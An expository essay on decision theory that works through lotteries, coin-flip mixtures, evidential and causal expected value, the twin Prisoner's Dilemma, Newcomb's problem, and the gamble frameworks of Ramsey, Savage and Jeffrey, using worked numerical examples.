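# Coin flips, lotteries and gambles on events when two agents' choices are correlated

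## Outcomes, lotteries, acts and two ways of valuing them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things the agent does not know. An agent can choose an act directly, such as taking an umbrella or leaving it at home, or choose to flip a coin. A coin flip here means using a coin, or any other device with set probabilities, and then doing whatever it picks. It seems natural that someone who flips a fair coin between two acts gets a half chance of what each act would have brought.

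That supposition becomes doubtful when a second agent's choice is correlated with the first agent's. Suppose a woman must either cooperate with her twin or defect. In decision theory, a twin is someone who reasons as she does, so he will probably cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, although neither choice causes the other. If she flips a coin to decide, he may flip a coin of his own, and his may fall the other way. She could then cooperate while he defects, which would have been unlikely if she had chosen either act directly. Whether she still gets half of what each act would have brought depends on exactly what his choice is correlated with. Stating this question precisely requires a few definitions and a way of valuing an outright act, which is an act chosen without a device such as a coin.

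### The basic terms

An outcome is everything the agent cares about in how things turn out. For someone who cares only about staying dry and travelling light, "dry, with an umbrella to carry" is a complete outcome. In a game between two people, the outcome is the pair of acts with its payoff.

An act is something the agent can do if she chooses, such as taking the umbrella. A state, such as rain or no rain, is a way the world may be that is outside her control and that, together with the act, fixes the outcome. An event is anything that may or may not happen, such as rain before noon, and it includes all the states in which it happens. A gamble on an event gives one outcome if the event happens and another if it does not, like a bet that pays $10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of choice on arrangements of this kind.

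A lottery is a list of outcomes with given probabilities that add up to one. A raffle ticket that pays $20 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/2 is a lottery, and so is $4 for certain. A mixture is a lottery made by combining two lotteries with weights p and 1 − p. If the raffle ticket has weight 1/4 and the certain $4 has weight 3/4, the mixture pays $20 with probability 1/8, nothing with probability 1/8 and $4 with probability 3/4. Unlike a bet on rain, a lottery doesn't specify which event leads to each outcome. That information matters when somebody else's behaviour also depends on the rain.

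The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from lotteries. In their theory the probabilities are part of the description of each option, so the agent never has to work them out, and a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries counts as the single lottery that results from multiplying the probabilities through. In 1947 they proved a theorem about agents whose preferences meet four conditions. The agent can rank any two lotteries, her ranking is transitive, and it is continuous (if L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M). The fourth condition is the independence axiom: if she prefers lottery L to M, then mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportion keeps the preference. For any such agent there are numbers for the outcomes, called utilities, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher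 expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

Utility need not be proportional to money. A person whose whole savings are $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, though the average prize is $2,000, and the theorem still applies to her. For simplicity, the examples below treat a dollar as worth one unit of utility. The raffle ticket then has an expected utility of 10, the certain $4 has 4, and the mixture above has 5.5, which is 1/4 of 10 plus 3/4 of 4. The expected utility of a mixture is always the weighted average of its parts' expected utilities. But a coin flip between two acts is a mixture of what they would bring only if each act brings the same lottery when the coin picks it as when the agent does it without a coin.

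### From acts to probabilities

An agent has to supply the probabilities of an act's outcomes from her credences, which are her degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and it is easy to do this badly. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She notes that whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun by not studying. In her table, not studying therefore dominates studying, meaning that it is better in every column. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as states outside her control, when studying changes how likely they are.

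She can repair the calculation by letting her credences vary with the act. In the textbook's numbers, studying has utility 1 if she passes and −8 if she fails, while not studying has utility 5 if she passes and −2 if she fails. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2·5 + 0.8·(−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

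Here studying is evidence that she will pass *because* it helps her pass, so it doesn't matter whether the 90% measures the evidence or the influence. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about cases, such as the twin case, in which an act is evidence for a good state but does nothing to bring it about.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983) takes its standard payoffs from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The table gives the payoff to the agent who chooses the row.

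| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

These numbers are utilities, which Hofstadter calls the reward (3), the punishment (1), the temptation (5) and the sucker's payoff (0). Defecting dominates cooperating, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Hofstadter also requires the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff to be lower than the reward. Here the average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

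The evidential value of an act is its expected payoff computed with the probabilities of the states *given that the act is done*:

V(A) = P(S₁ | A)·u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A)·u(A, Sₙ)

Suppose the agent thinks her twin will match her outright act with probability c, whichever act it is. If she cooperates, she gets 3 when he matches her and 0 when he does not. If she defects, she gets 1 when he matches her and 5 when he does not.

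V(cooperate) = 3c + 0·(1 − c) = 3c

V(defect) = 1·c + 5·(1 − c) = 5 − 4c

Cooperation has the higher evidential value when c exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714. If her twin matches her choice nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If the twin matches her choice six times in ten, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so even an evidential decision theorist defects.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. It equals (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)), where T is the temptation payoff, S the sucker's payoff, R the reward and P the punishment. Here that is 5/(5 + 2). The prison terms in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* are 1 year each if both stay silent, 5 each if both confess, and 0 for the confessor and 8 for the other if only one confesses, which gives a threshold of 2/3. The textbook's agent is 80% confident that both prisoners will make the same choice, so she expects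 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses.

The causal value of an act is its expected payoff computed with credences about what the act *would bring about*:

U(A) = P(S₁ // A)·u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ // A)·u(A, Sₙ)

The double stroke, which the textbook also uses, marks a different kind of "if". In the textbook's example, if we suppose that Nazi Germany *did* have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped Hitler from using them, since we know he never did. If we ask what would have happened if Germany *had* acquired them, we conclude from his character that he would probably have used them. In the first kind of supposition, we keep the evidence and revise our account of events to fit it. Evidential value uses this kind. In the second, we start from the world as it was, change one thing and follow the effects. Causal value uses this kind.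 Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin with the second kind, saying that a person weighing a major decision should ask of each act what would happen if she performed it.

Nothing the agent does will influence her twin, so her credence q that he cooperates is the same whether she supposes that she were to cooperate or that she were to defect.

U(cooperate) = 3q + 0·(1 − q) = 3q

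U(defect) = 5q + 1·(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is ahead by 1 + q, which is at least 1 for any q. How closely the twin resembles her can affect this gap only by changing q. As she becomes sure that she will cooperate, she should also become surer that he will, but this raises q and so widens the gap in favour of defection.

Causal decision theorists have written their formula in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces one version to a 1972 letter in which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to cooperate, he would cooperate". David Lewis preferred to build causation into the states, which he called "dependency hypotheses". Each is a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Two matter in the twin case, "he cooperates whatever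 I do" and "he defects whatever I do", and the agent weights them by her unconditional credences. The two versions agree for outright acts against a twin.

### Which states count

One can also draw the same game with the states "my twin matches me" and "my twin does the opposite" as columns. Cooperating then yields 3 if the twin matches and 0 if not, while defecting yields 1 if the twin matches and 5 if not, so neither act dominates the other. The credence in a match is c for both acts, so weighting the payoffs in each row by c and 1 − c again gives 3c for cooperating and 5 − 4c for defecting.

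An evidential decision theorist accepts this table because its states are probabilistically independent of the acts. A causal decision theorist rejects it, as she rejects the student's table, because its states depend causally on the acts. If the twin is going to cooperate, the agent produces a match by cooperating and a mismatch by defecting. The causal decision theorist would instead use the twin's choices as the states, since the agent's act doesn't affect what the twin does. Each theorist therefore thinks the other is making the student's mistake.

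The two values agree whenever an agent's act gives her no evidence about what the other person will do. If her credence that her twin cooperates is q given that she cooperates and also q given that she defects, the evidential formula reduces to the causal one and both favour defection. Some defenders of evidential decision theory, including the philosopher Ellery Eells, have argued that a reflective agent usually ends up in this position. They argue that whatever makes the twins alike works through their beliefs and desires, so an agent who already knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about her twin from her act. The argument is strongest when the common cause produces a desire she can notice before she acts. It looks weaker when the twin resembles her in how she gets from her desires to a decision, since she may not know what she will decide until she finishes reasoning.

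### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of the conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both.

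| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she is 95% confident that the prediction is correct. The evidential value of taking one box is 0.95 · 1,000,000 = 950,000, and the evidential value of taking both is 0.05 · 1,001,000 + 0.95 · 1,000 = 51,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. For the causal value, let p be her credence that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

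Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, follows the causal calculation through the agent's deliberation, with prizes of $100 and $10. The values change as she makes up her mind, but taking both boxes always ranks higher. Once she is certain that she will take both and that the predictor foresaw it, taking both is worth 10 and taking one is worth 0. Once she is certain that she will take one, taking both is worth 110 and taking one is worth 100.

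The main argument for taking one box is that people who did so nearly always left with a million dollars, while people who took both nearly always left with a thousand. In the twin version with Newcomb-sized prizes that Heighn describes in *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, two causal decision theorists leave with $1,000 each and two evidential ones with $1,000,000 each. Causal decision theorists reply that the millionaires had better options than the others and failed to choose the best one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the millionaires to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than other passengers, though buying the ticket doesn't make anyone rich. It also argues that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whatever she saw.

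Nozick's own argument concerned a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice cannot alter who his father was. Lewis later generalized the charge, writing that the non-causal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Nozick was more careful about what the example proves. In a letter printed in Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he wrote that finding an easy case of the same shape is not enough to settle a hard one, because whatever makes the hard case hard might also change the answer. Most of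 the column's readers disagreed with him about Newcomb's problem. Of the first 148 who wrote in, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Philosophers have not reached agreement since.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the twin Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. Each prisoner can take or decline a visible thousand dollars, and gets a million if and only if the *other* declines. The payoffs are those in the table above, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. That choice can serve as a prediction because a good way to predict what someone will do is to watch a replica of her in the same predicament, and the other prisoner is a replica, though perhaps a poor one. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed that the problems are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends the claim, but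 each of the two calculations gives the same result in both problems for anyone with these payoffs and credences.

Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree even when one prisoner is a poor replica of the other. Lewis calculated that with a thousand at stake against a million, they disagree once the average estimated reliability of the "prediction" exceeds 0.5005. This threshold is far below the 5/7 of the smaller game because the million is so much larger than the thousand. Lewis himself would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were. In a footnote, he listed the situations in which the reliability is too low and both theories favour defection: the prisoners may be too unlike, the thousand may be worth too much relative to the million, or they may be alike in being "apt to choose at random".

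## When a coin flip is a mixture of outcomes

Suppose a coin picks act A with probability p and act B with probability 1 − p, where p is neither 0 nor 1, and the agent does what it picks. The probability that she does A in state S is the probability that the coin picks A, multiplied by the probability of S given that it does:

P(A and S | flip) = p · P(S | the coin picks A)

In a mixture of what the two acts bring outright, the same combination of act and state has the probability

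p · P(S | A outright)

Since p appears in both lines, they are equal exactly when S has the same probability whether the coin picks A or she chooses A outright. The same holds for B and for every other state. A coin flip is therefore the mixture of the outcomes of choosing each act outright exactly when, for each act, every state has the same probability whether the coin picks the act or the agent chooses it outright.

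This derivation requires that the act and the state together fix the outcome, so that having tossed a coin makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. It also requires that each combination of act and state count as a separate outcome, as it does in a two-agent game, where the outcome includes what both agents do.

The expected value of a flip is always a weighted average of some kind, whether or not the condition holds:

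V(flip) = p · V(A when the coin picks it) + (1 − p) · V(B when the coin picks it)

If the condition holds, each act is worth the same when the coin picks it as when the agent chooses it outright, so the flip is worth p · V(A) + (1 − p) · V(B). Plommer derives this result for two acts and two states. He assumes that the agent's credence in each state, given an act, is the same whether she planned to do that act for certain or only with some probability.

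A flip can have the same expected value as the mixture without being the mixture. Suppose a game show host pays $10 to a guest who opens the left box outright, but if a coin sent her to that box, he pays her either $20 or nothing, with equal chances. The left box is worth $10 on average in both cases, so the flip and the mixture have the same expected value, but only the flip can pay $20. If the guest badly needs $10 and has little use for more, the flip is worse for her than the mixture. Two options have the same expected utility for every agent if and only if they give every outcome the same probability. If the probabilities differ, some outcome is more probable under one option, and an agent who cares only about that outcome will prefer that option.

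### A boxing match and two animals

Plommer describes a bet on a boxing match for which the condition holds. Bill, the champion, is fighting Ted, the underdog, and the agent thinks Bill will win with probability 0.7. A $10 bet on Bill makes a profit of $2 if he wins, and a $10 bet on Ted makes a profit of $30 if he wins.

V(bet on Bill) = 0.7 · 2 + 0.3 · (−10) = −1.6

V(bet on Ted) = 0.3 · 30 + 0.7 · (−10) = 2

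If she accepts the bet, a fair coin decides which boxer she backs. She then has a 0.35 chance of winning on Bill, a 0.15 chance of winning on Ted and a 0.5 chance of losing her stake, so the bet is worth 0.35 · 2 + 0.15 · 30 + 0.5 · (−10) = 0.2. (Plommer's draft lists the two winning payoffs as 12 and 40, but its sum uses 2 and 30.) Averaging the values of the two separate bets, −1.6 for Bill and 2 for Ted, also gives 0.2. The average works because Bill is 70% likely to win whichever way the coin lands.

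In Plommer's "Pet Bet", the average gives the wrong answer. The agent asks an animal shelter for two pets, and the staff toss a fair coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. She knows that the animals will be brothers called Tom and Tim, but not their species. She and a friend bet $100 on whether Tim is a cat or a dog. Either side of this bet is fair, since she is equally likely to win or lose $100. Her friend then proposes a rule for choosing sides. If Tom is a cat, she must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, she must bet that Tim is a cat.

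The arrangement is certain to lose her $100, because the brothers belong to the same species and she always bets that Tim is the species Tom isn't. The friend argues that it is fair because it gives her one fair bet half the time and another the rest of the time. The bet on "dog" would be fair if she simply chose it, since Tim would then be a dog with probability 1/2. But when Tom's species determines her bet, she bets on "dog" only if Tom is a cat, so Tim is a dog with probability 0. The same reasoning applies to "cat", so each bet is worth −$100, and so is their average.

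The size of the error depends on how closely the two animals are related. If they belong to the same species with probability r, the arrangement is worth 100 · (1 − r) − 100 · r, or 100 − 200r. For two unrelated animals, r might be 1/2, and the arrangement would be fair, as the friend claims. For brothers, r is 1, so the arrangement is worth −100. If the friend reversed the rule and had her bet that Tim is the same species as his brother Tom, she would be certain to win.

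Errors can cancel when two combinations of act and state bring the same outcome. In a variant of the same bet, suppose a separate fair coin picks her side, but the shelter sends cats with probability 0.6 to anyone who lets a coin decide. She wins with probability 0.6 when the coin makes her bet on "cat" and 0.4 when it makes her bet on "dog". The condition fails for both acts, but her overall chance of winning is still 1/2, so if she cares only about the money, the flip gives her the same lottery as the mixture. Errors cannot cancel in this way in a two-agent game, because cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a cooperator are different outcomes even if someone values them equally.

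### When the toss itself makes a difference

Kevin Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, describes a cook who wants to know whether her soufflé has fallen. She can open the oven to look, but that may make the soufflé fall if it hasn't finished cooking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it is at a stage where opening the door would ruin it, and no risk if she leaves the door shut. If she flips a fair coin to decide whether to open the door, she has a 15% chance of ruining the soufflé, the average of 30% and 0%.

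In the soufflé case, the coin flip is a mixture of outcomes even though the cook's act affects whether the soufflé falls, because opening the door does the same damage whether or not a coin led the cook to do it. An agent's acts can therefore influence the result however strongly without violating the condition, provided that each act has the same influence when a coin picks it.

Zollman contrasts the soufflé with a tray of two cookies, one much larger than the other, which a judgmental acquaintance offers to a guest. He will think her greedy if she takes the larger cookie and unreasonably modest if she takes the smaller one, but he may think better of her if he sees her toss a coin first. Suppose the large cookie is worth 3 to her, the small one 1, and his bad opinion −4. Taking the large cookie outright is worth −1 and taking the small one −3, so an even mixture of the two is worth −2.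 If the toss avoids his bad opinion, the flip is worth 2, more than either outright act.

His disposition to approve of people who toss coins is a state in the strict sense, unlike his opinion, which she can affect. The disposition is equally probable however she decides. But in that state, taking the large cookie brings one outcome when she chooses it outright and another when the coin picks it, so the act and the state no longer fix the outcome. If she tossed the coin in secret, he would see only which cookie she took and judge her as before, and the flip would again be worth −2. Zollman points out that she would do better still by tossing the coin in front of him and taking the large cookie however it fell, because his opinion depends on seeing her toss a coin and not on whether the coin decides.

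There is some evidence for this. Zollman cites an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which people were more forgiving of an apparently unfair act if it resulted from a coin flip, even though the person who benefited could have acted fairly without flipping a coin.

A coin flip can make a difference even when nobody else is watching. A traveller may enjoy not knowing which of two flights a coin will book for her. Zollman observes that decision theorists could include this pleasure in the description of the outcomes, but the traveller's four possible outcomes would then become eight, since she could reach each one with or without the coin. The flip would no longer be a mixture of the outcomes of choosing each flight outright, because choosing outright never brings the pleasure of flipping.

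### Why a flip should never beat the best act in it

Many people toss coins over what to order or which job to take, and some go to the trouble of finding a fair coin. According to the standard argument in decision theory, they can never gain by it. Its premises are these:

- The agent has a definite credence in each state and values every option by its expected utility.
- An act brings the same outcome in a given state whether she chooses it outright or a coin picks it.
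- The states are equally probable whatever she chooses, including when she chooses to flip.
- The way the coin falls is independent of the states.
- One toss picks one act, and she could have done that act outright.

From the second, third and fourth premises it follows that, in every state, the flip gives her A's outcome with probability p and B's with probability 1 − p. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2014), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, set up their general theory of such choices in this way. When the agent maximises expected utility, they weight each payoff by the coin's chance of picking the act times her credence in the state, a product that is correct only if the two are independent. Summing over the states gives

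EU(flip) = p · EU(A) + (1 − p) · EU(B)

The average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one, so the flip is never worth more than the better act. If the gambler in the boxing example were free to choose, a coin that made her back Bill with probability p would be worth 2 − 3.6p. She should therefore back Ted outright, since any chance of backing Bill lowers that value.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, generalizes the argument slightly. If a rule for valuing options sometimes values a mixture below the average value of its parts, but never above it, then no mixture can beat the best act in it. To show that an agent should strictly prefer to flip, one must therefore use a rule that sometimes values a mixture above that average, or find a case in which the flip is not a mixture.

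On this argument, she may flip only when the two acts are equally good, and even then she has no reason to. Zollman adds that a coin is an odd way to resolve indecision between two equally good options, since a coin can have any bias and she would now have infinitely many equally good options. The argument also gives her no reason to prefer a fair coin to a biased one. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026) notes that experiments have found a widespread tendency to choose mixtures, which does not fit the argument well.

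The boxing bet satisfies every premise except the last, since the gambler cannot choose a boxer outright, and this affects only which options she has. In the Pet Bet, the device is not independent of the states, and in the variant where the shelter favours coin-tossers with cats, the probabilities of the states depend on the agent's choice. In the examples of the cookies and the traveller who enjoys suspense, an act's outcome depends on how the agent comes to do it. Whether the soufflé example violates a premise depends on how one describes the states. If the state is whether an open door would ruin the soufflé, all the premises hold. Zollman counts the soufflé's falling as a state. On that description the act changes the probabilities of the states, but the conclusion still holds because opening the door by coin and opening it outright change them equally. Fairness and some attitudes to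 risk can also lead people to prefer flipping, which raises questions about the first premise or about what counts as an outcome.

The last premise, that one toss picks one act, can fail in a case Zollman takes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. An absent-minded professor is driving home past two identical barns and must turn just after the second. Getting home is worth 3. When she sees a barn, she cannot remember whether she has already passed one, so without a coin she must either turn at the first barn, which is worth 0, or never turn, which is worth 1.

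If she tosses a coin at each barn and turns with probability 1/4, she turns too early with probability 1/4, gets home with probability 3/4 · 1/4 = 3/16 and misses the turn with probability 9/16. Her expected utility is 3 · 3/16 + 1 · 9/16 = 9/8, which is more than she would get from always turning (0) or never turning (1). A single toss before she set off, with the same 1/4 chance of turning, would have been worth 3/4, the weighted average of 0 and 1. Tossing again at each barn does better because it gives her a chance of getting home, which she doesn't have with either outright act. Zollman therefore treats the case as a success for randomising but not for mixing.

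Icard argues that poor memory often makes randomising worthwhile in this way. He imagines a driver who will meet 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance of a hidden patrol officer who will give her a ticket costing 20 if she drives through. Each stop wears out the car more than the last, and K stops cost 1.1 to the power K in total. If she could keep count, her best plan would be to stop 32 times and drive through three times, at an expected cost of about 27.1. If she forgets every sign once she has passed it, her expected cost is about 28.1 if she always stops, 71 if she never stops, and about 27.4 if she drives through each sign with a probability of 10%.

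The argument is awkward for statisticians because it seems to make randomised trials pointless. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective*, reject that conclusion, which they say comes from using the theory naively. Berry and Kadane (1997), in *Optimal Bayesian Randomization*, give a model in which randomising is strictly best. Its main feature is that several parties make different decisions and observe different data. Zollman describes a simple case of this kind, in which a scientist, Ann, may randomise her patients between treatments because her colleague Bob would distrust any assignment she made herself. Like the guest with the cookies, she randomises because of how someone else would judge her choice.

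### Why the coin must be independent of the states

Zollman requires the agent's randomising device to come from outside the decision problem and to be uncorrelated with the states. His example is a traveller choosing between a short trip with a tight connection and a longer, safer one. The first flight is late with probability 0.2, in which case she misses the tight connection. The short trip has utility 1 if she makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. Suppose the long trip has utility 0.5 if the first flight is on time, since she will regret not taking the short one, and 0.7 if it is late.

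The short trip is then worth 0.8 and the long one 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.54. An independent coin that picks the short trip with probability 0.8 is worth 0.748, which is between the two. A device that also picks the short trip 80% of the time, but does so exactly when the first flight will be on time, is worth 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.94, more than either trip. Zollman calls such a device "effectively magical". It would let the traveller act on information about the delay that she is assumed not to have when she books. If she had that information, she could use it directly and would not need a coin.

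A device can ruin a bet even if it has no causal influence on the states. Tom's species does this, although it does not influence Tim's, since the shelter's coin determined both. Icard's version of the standard argument assumes only that the agent's choice does not *causally* affect the states, which he notes is weaker than assuming that it gives her no evidence about them. For example, an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who cannot see the agent's choice may still be good at predicting it.

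A coin flip may not be a mixture even if the coin is independent of the states. Given that she flips such a coin, each state has the same probability whichever way the coin falls. For the flip to be a mixture, each state must also have that probability when she does A outright and when she does B outright. So if her outright acts are evidence about the states, the flip cannot be a mixture.

Suppose the woman with a twin thinks he is 90% likely to cooperate if she cooperates outright and 10% likely if she defects outright. If her coin is independent of his choice, he is equally likely to cooperate whether it lands heads or tails, so the probability cannot be 90% in one case and 10% in the other. Her flip meets the condition only if his choice is correlated with how her coin lands, so that he is 90% likely to cooperate when it tells her to cooperate and 10% likely when it tells her to defect.

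## Acts as gambles on events

One can describe a risky option without giving any probabilities, by listing what it yields in each event. Cooperating with a twin is the gamble "3 if the twin cooperates, 0 if not", and defecting is the gamble "5 if the twin cooperates, 1 if not". To turn either gamble into a lottery, one has to supply a probability that the twin cooperates, and it matters whether one may use the same probability for both acts.

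### Ramsey's gambles

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted to define degrees of belief and measure them from a person's preferences. *Bayesian decision theories* (2016), a chapter of the book *Rational Decision and Causality*, uses the notation [O₁, p, O₂] for a gamble that gives O₁ if the proposition p is true and O₂ if it is false. Cooperating is then [3, he cooperates, 0], which is the same gamble as [0, he defects, 3]. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a gamble, with O₁ and O₂ the same.

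*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* outlines the three steps of Ramsey's method. He first looks for a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake and thinks as likely to be true as false. Suppose she wants $10 and is indifferent between getting it if the next card is red and getting it if the next card is black. She must then think the two colours equally likely. Ramsey next uses gambles on such a proposition to measure her preferences. If she is indifferent between a week in Paris and a gamble that gives her a week in Rome if the card is one colour and a week at home if it is the other, then she values Paris halfway between the other two.

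Once he has a scale of utilities, he can measure her credence in any other proposition. If she would exchange the gamble [O₁, p, O₂] for outcome C and no less, then

credence in p = (u(C) − u(O₂)) / (u(O₁) − u(O₂))

For example, if she values a bet that pays 3 if it rains and 0 otherwise at exactly 2.1, her credence in rain is 2.1/3, or 0.7.

### Savage's acts

In Savage's theory of 1954, an act is a function that assigns one outcome to every state. If the states are "he cooperates" and "he defects", cooperating assigns 3 to the first and 0 to the second. With more states, an act can have more than two outcomes. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, treats such an act as a string of conditionals, one for each state, of the form "if the state is X, then outcome c will result".

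Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms behaves as if she had a probability for each state and ranked acts by their expected utility. Her bets show which events she thinks are more likely. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than if her horse wins, she thinks rain is more likely. One of the axioms requires her to make the same choice whatever the prize is.

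Savage's theory assigns probabilities only to events made up of states. Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that the theory contains no probability of a state conditional on an act. An agent therefore cannot use it to express the belief that her twin is more likely to cooperate if she does.

Savage also assumed that there is an act for every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. This is awkward in a two-agent game, because "we both cooperate" can't be the outcome in a state where the other agent defects. Savage's assumption still implies that some act has that outcome in that state, and the agent must rank that act against the others. Bradley notes that Ramsey's theory, unlike Savage's assumption, allows outcomes to be described so fully that they include the state.

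### When a gamble is a single lottery

Suppose the woman thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that her twin will match her outright act nine times in ten. Her overall credence that he cooperates is then 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5. Before she decides, a bystander gives her a ticket that pays 3 if the twin cooperates and 0 if he defects. Holding the ticket gives her no evidence about what either of them will do, so she has a 0.5 chance of getting 3.

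Cooperating is the same gamble as the ticket, since it pays the same amounts in the same events. But given that she cooperates, he cooperates with probability 0.9, so on an evidential calculation she has a 0.9 chance of getting 3. Cooperating is therefore worth 2.7, while the ticket is worth 1.5.

A gamble therefore corresponds to a single lottery only if the event has the same probability whichever option the agent takes. In the boxing match, Bill had a 0.7 chance of winning whichever boxer the gambler backed, so one could use 0.7 to convert every bet on the match into a lottery. An evidential decision theorist can't use a single probability in the twin case, because she thinks her twin will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. A causal decision theorist uses 0.5 for both options, because her choice doesn't influence her twin's. She values cooperating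 at 1.5, the same as the ticket, and defecting at 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 1 = 3.

### Jeffrey's objection to gambles

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that gambles presuppose causal relations between events and prizes. His book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) has a section called "Gambles as Causal Relationships", followed by one called "Our Theory Is Noncausal".

An agent can easily believe that she has been offered a bet that pays $10 if it rains, because a bookmaker can see whether it rains and pay her. But Ramsey and Savage also need gambles whose outcomes nobody could deliver, such as "her mother recovers if this coin lands heads and stays ill if it lands tails". To believe that she had been offered this gamble, the agent would have to believe that a coin could control an illness. That would change her view of how illnesses work, and perhaps of much else, so her response might reveal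 little about her current credences. The two gambles in the twin game don't have this problem, since the rules of the game connect the twin's choice to the agent's payoff. However, a theory that derives credences and utilities from preferences needs far more gambles than a single game provides.

Jeffrey's alternative was to value propositions. Jeffrey's *Decision*, a later text, treats an option as a proposition that the agent can make true, and defines the desirability of any proposition A as her expected utility conditional on A:

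des(A) = E(u | A)

If A is an outright act, this is its evidential value. An agent can also rank propositions she can't affect, such as that tomorrow will be sunny, without being offered them as prizes.

Since acts and states are both propositions, a complete description of how things turn out can include what the agent did. Jeffrey compares a chance to earn $1,000 by working with a chance to steal it. The money is the same, but the agent may prefer to have earned it. One can record the difference by splitting each state in which she gains the money into one in which she works for it and one in which she steals it.

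Ramsey makes new prospects by attaching outcomes to events, whereas Jeffrey can join two propositions with "or". If A and B can't both be true, then

des(A or B) = w · des(A) + (1 − w) · des(B)

where w is the probability of A given that one of them is true. In the twin example, "I cooperate or I defect" has a desirability of 0.5 · 2.7 + 0.5 · 1.4 = 2.05. The weights here are her credences about what she will do, and no coin is involved.

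Jeffrey can also describe the decision to let a coin choose. Suppose the agent adopts the policy of doing O₁ if a proposition C is true and O₂ if it is false. Her credence in O₁ given C then becomes near one, as does her credence in O₂ given that C is false. She also expects to find out whether C is true. Jeffrey writes "near" one because she may misread the coin, bungle the act or change her mind.

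Skyrms points out that Jeffrey's approach still needs causal judgements to identify which propositions are acts, since an act is a proposition the agent has the power to make true. He also reports that cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that evidential value isn't always the right guide to choice.

In *Decision*, Jeffrey instead suggests that Newcomb problems may not be proper decision problems, because they supply too many probabilities. Suppose the woman learns that her twin cooperates with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. Suppose she also learns that, given that he cooperates, she cooperates with probability 0.9. By Jeffrey's formula, her odds of cooperating are

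(0.9 · 0.1) / (0.1 · 0.9) = 1

The information has fixed her credence that she will cooperate at 1/2, though this credence ought to change as she makes up her mind. But the argument works only if she has the third number. One can state the twin problem without it, because the first two numbers are enough for the evidential calculation and leave her credence about her own act free to change.

Bradley argues that Savage's and Jeffrey's rules are compatible because they apply to different things. Savage's rule values a conditional prospect, such as "3 if he cooperates, 0 if not", by weighting each outcome by the probability of the state in which it occurs. Jeffrey's rule values a factual proposition, such as "I cooperate", by weighting each way it could be true by the probability of that way given that the proposition is true. The woman can consistently value the prospect at 1.5 and the proposition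 at 2.7. This removes the apparent contradiction, but she still has to decide which value to use when choosing whether to cooperate.

### States that no act can influence

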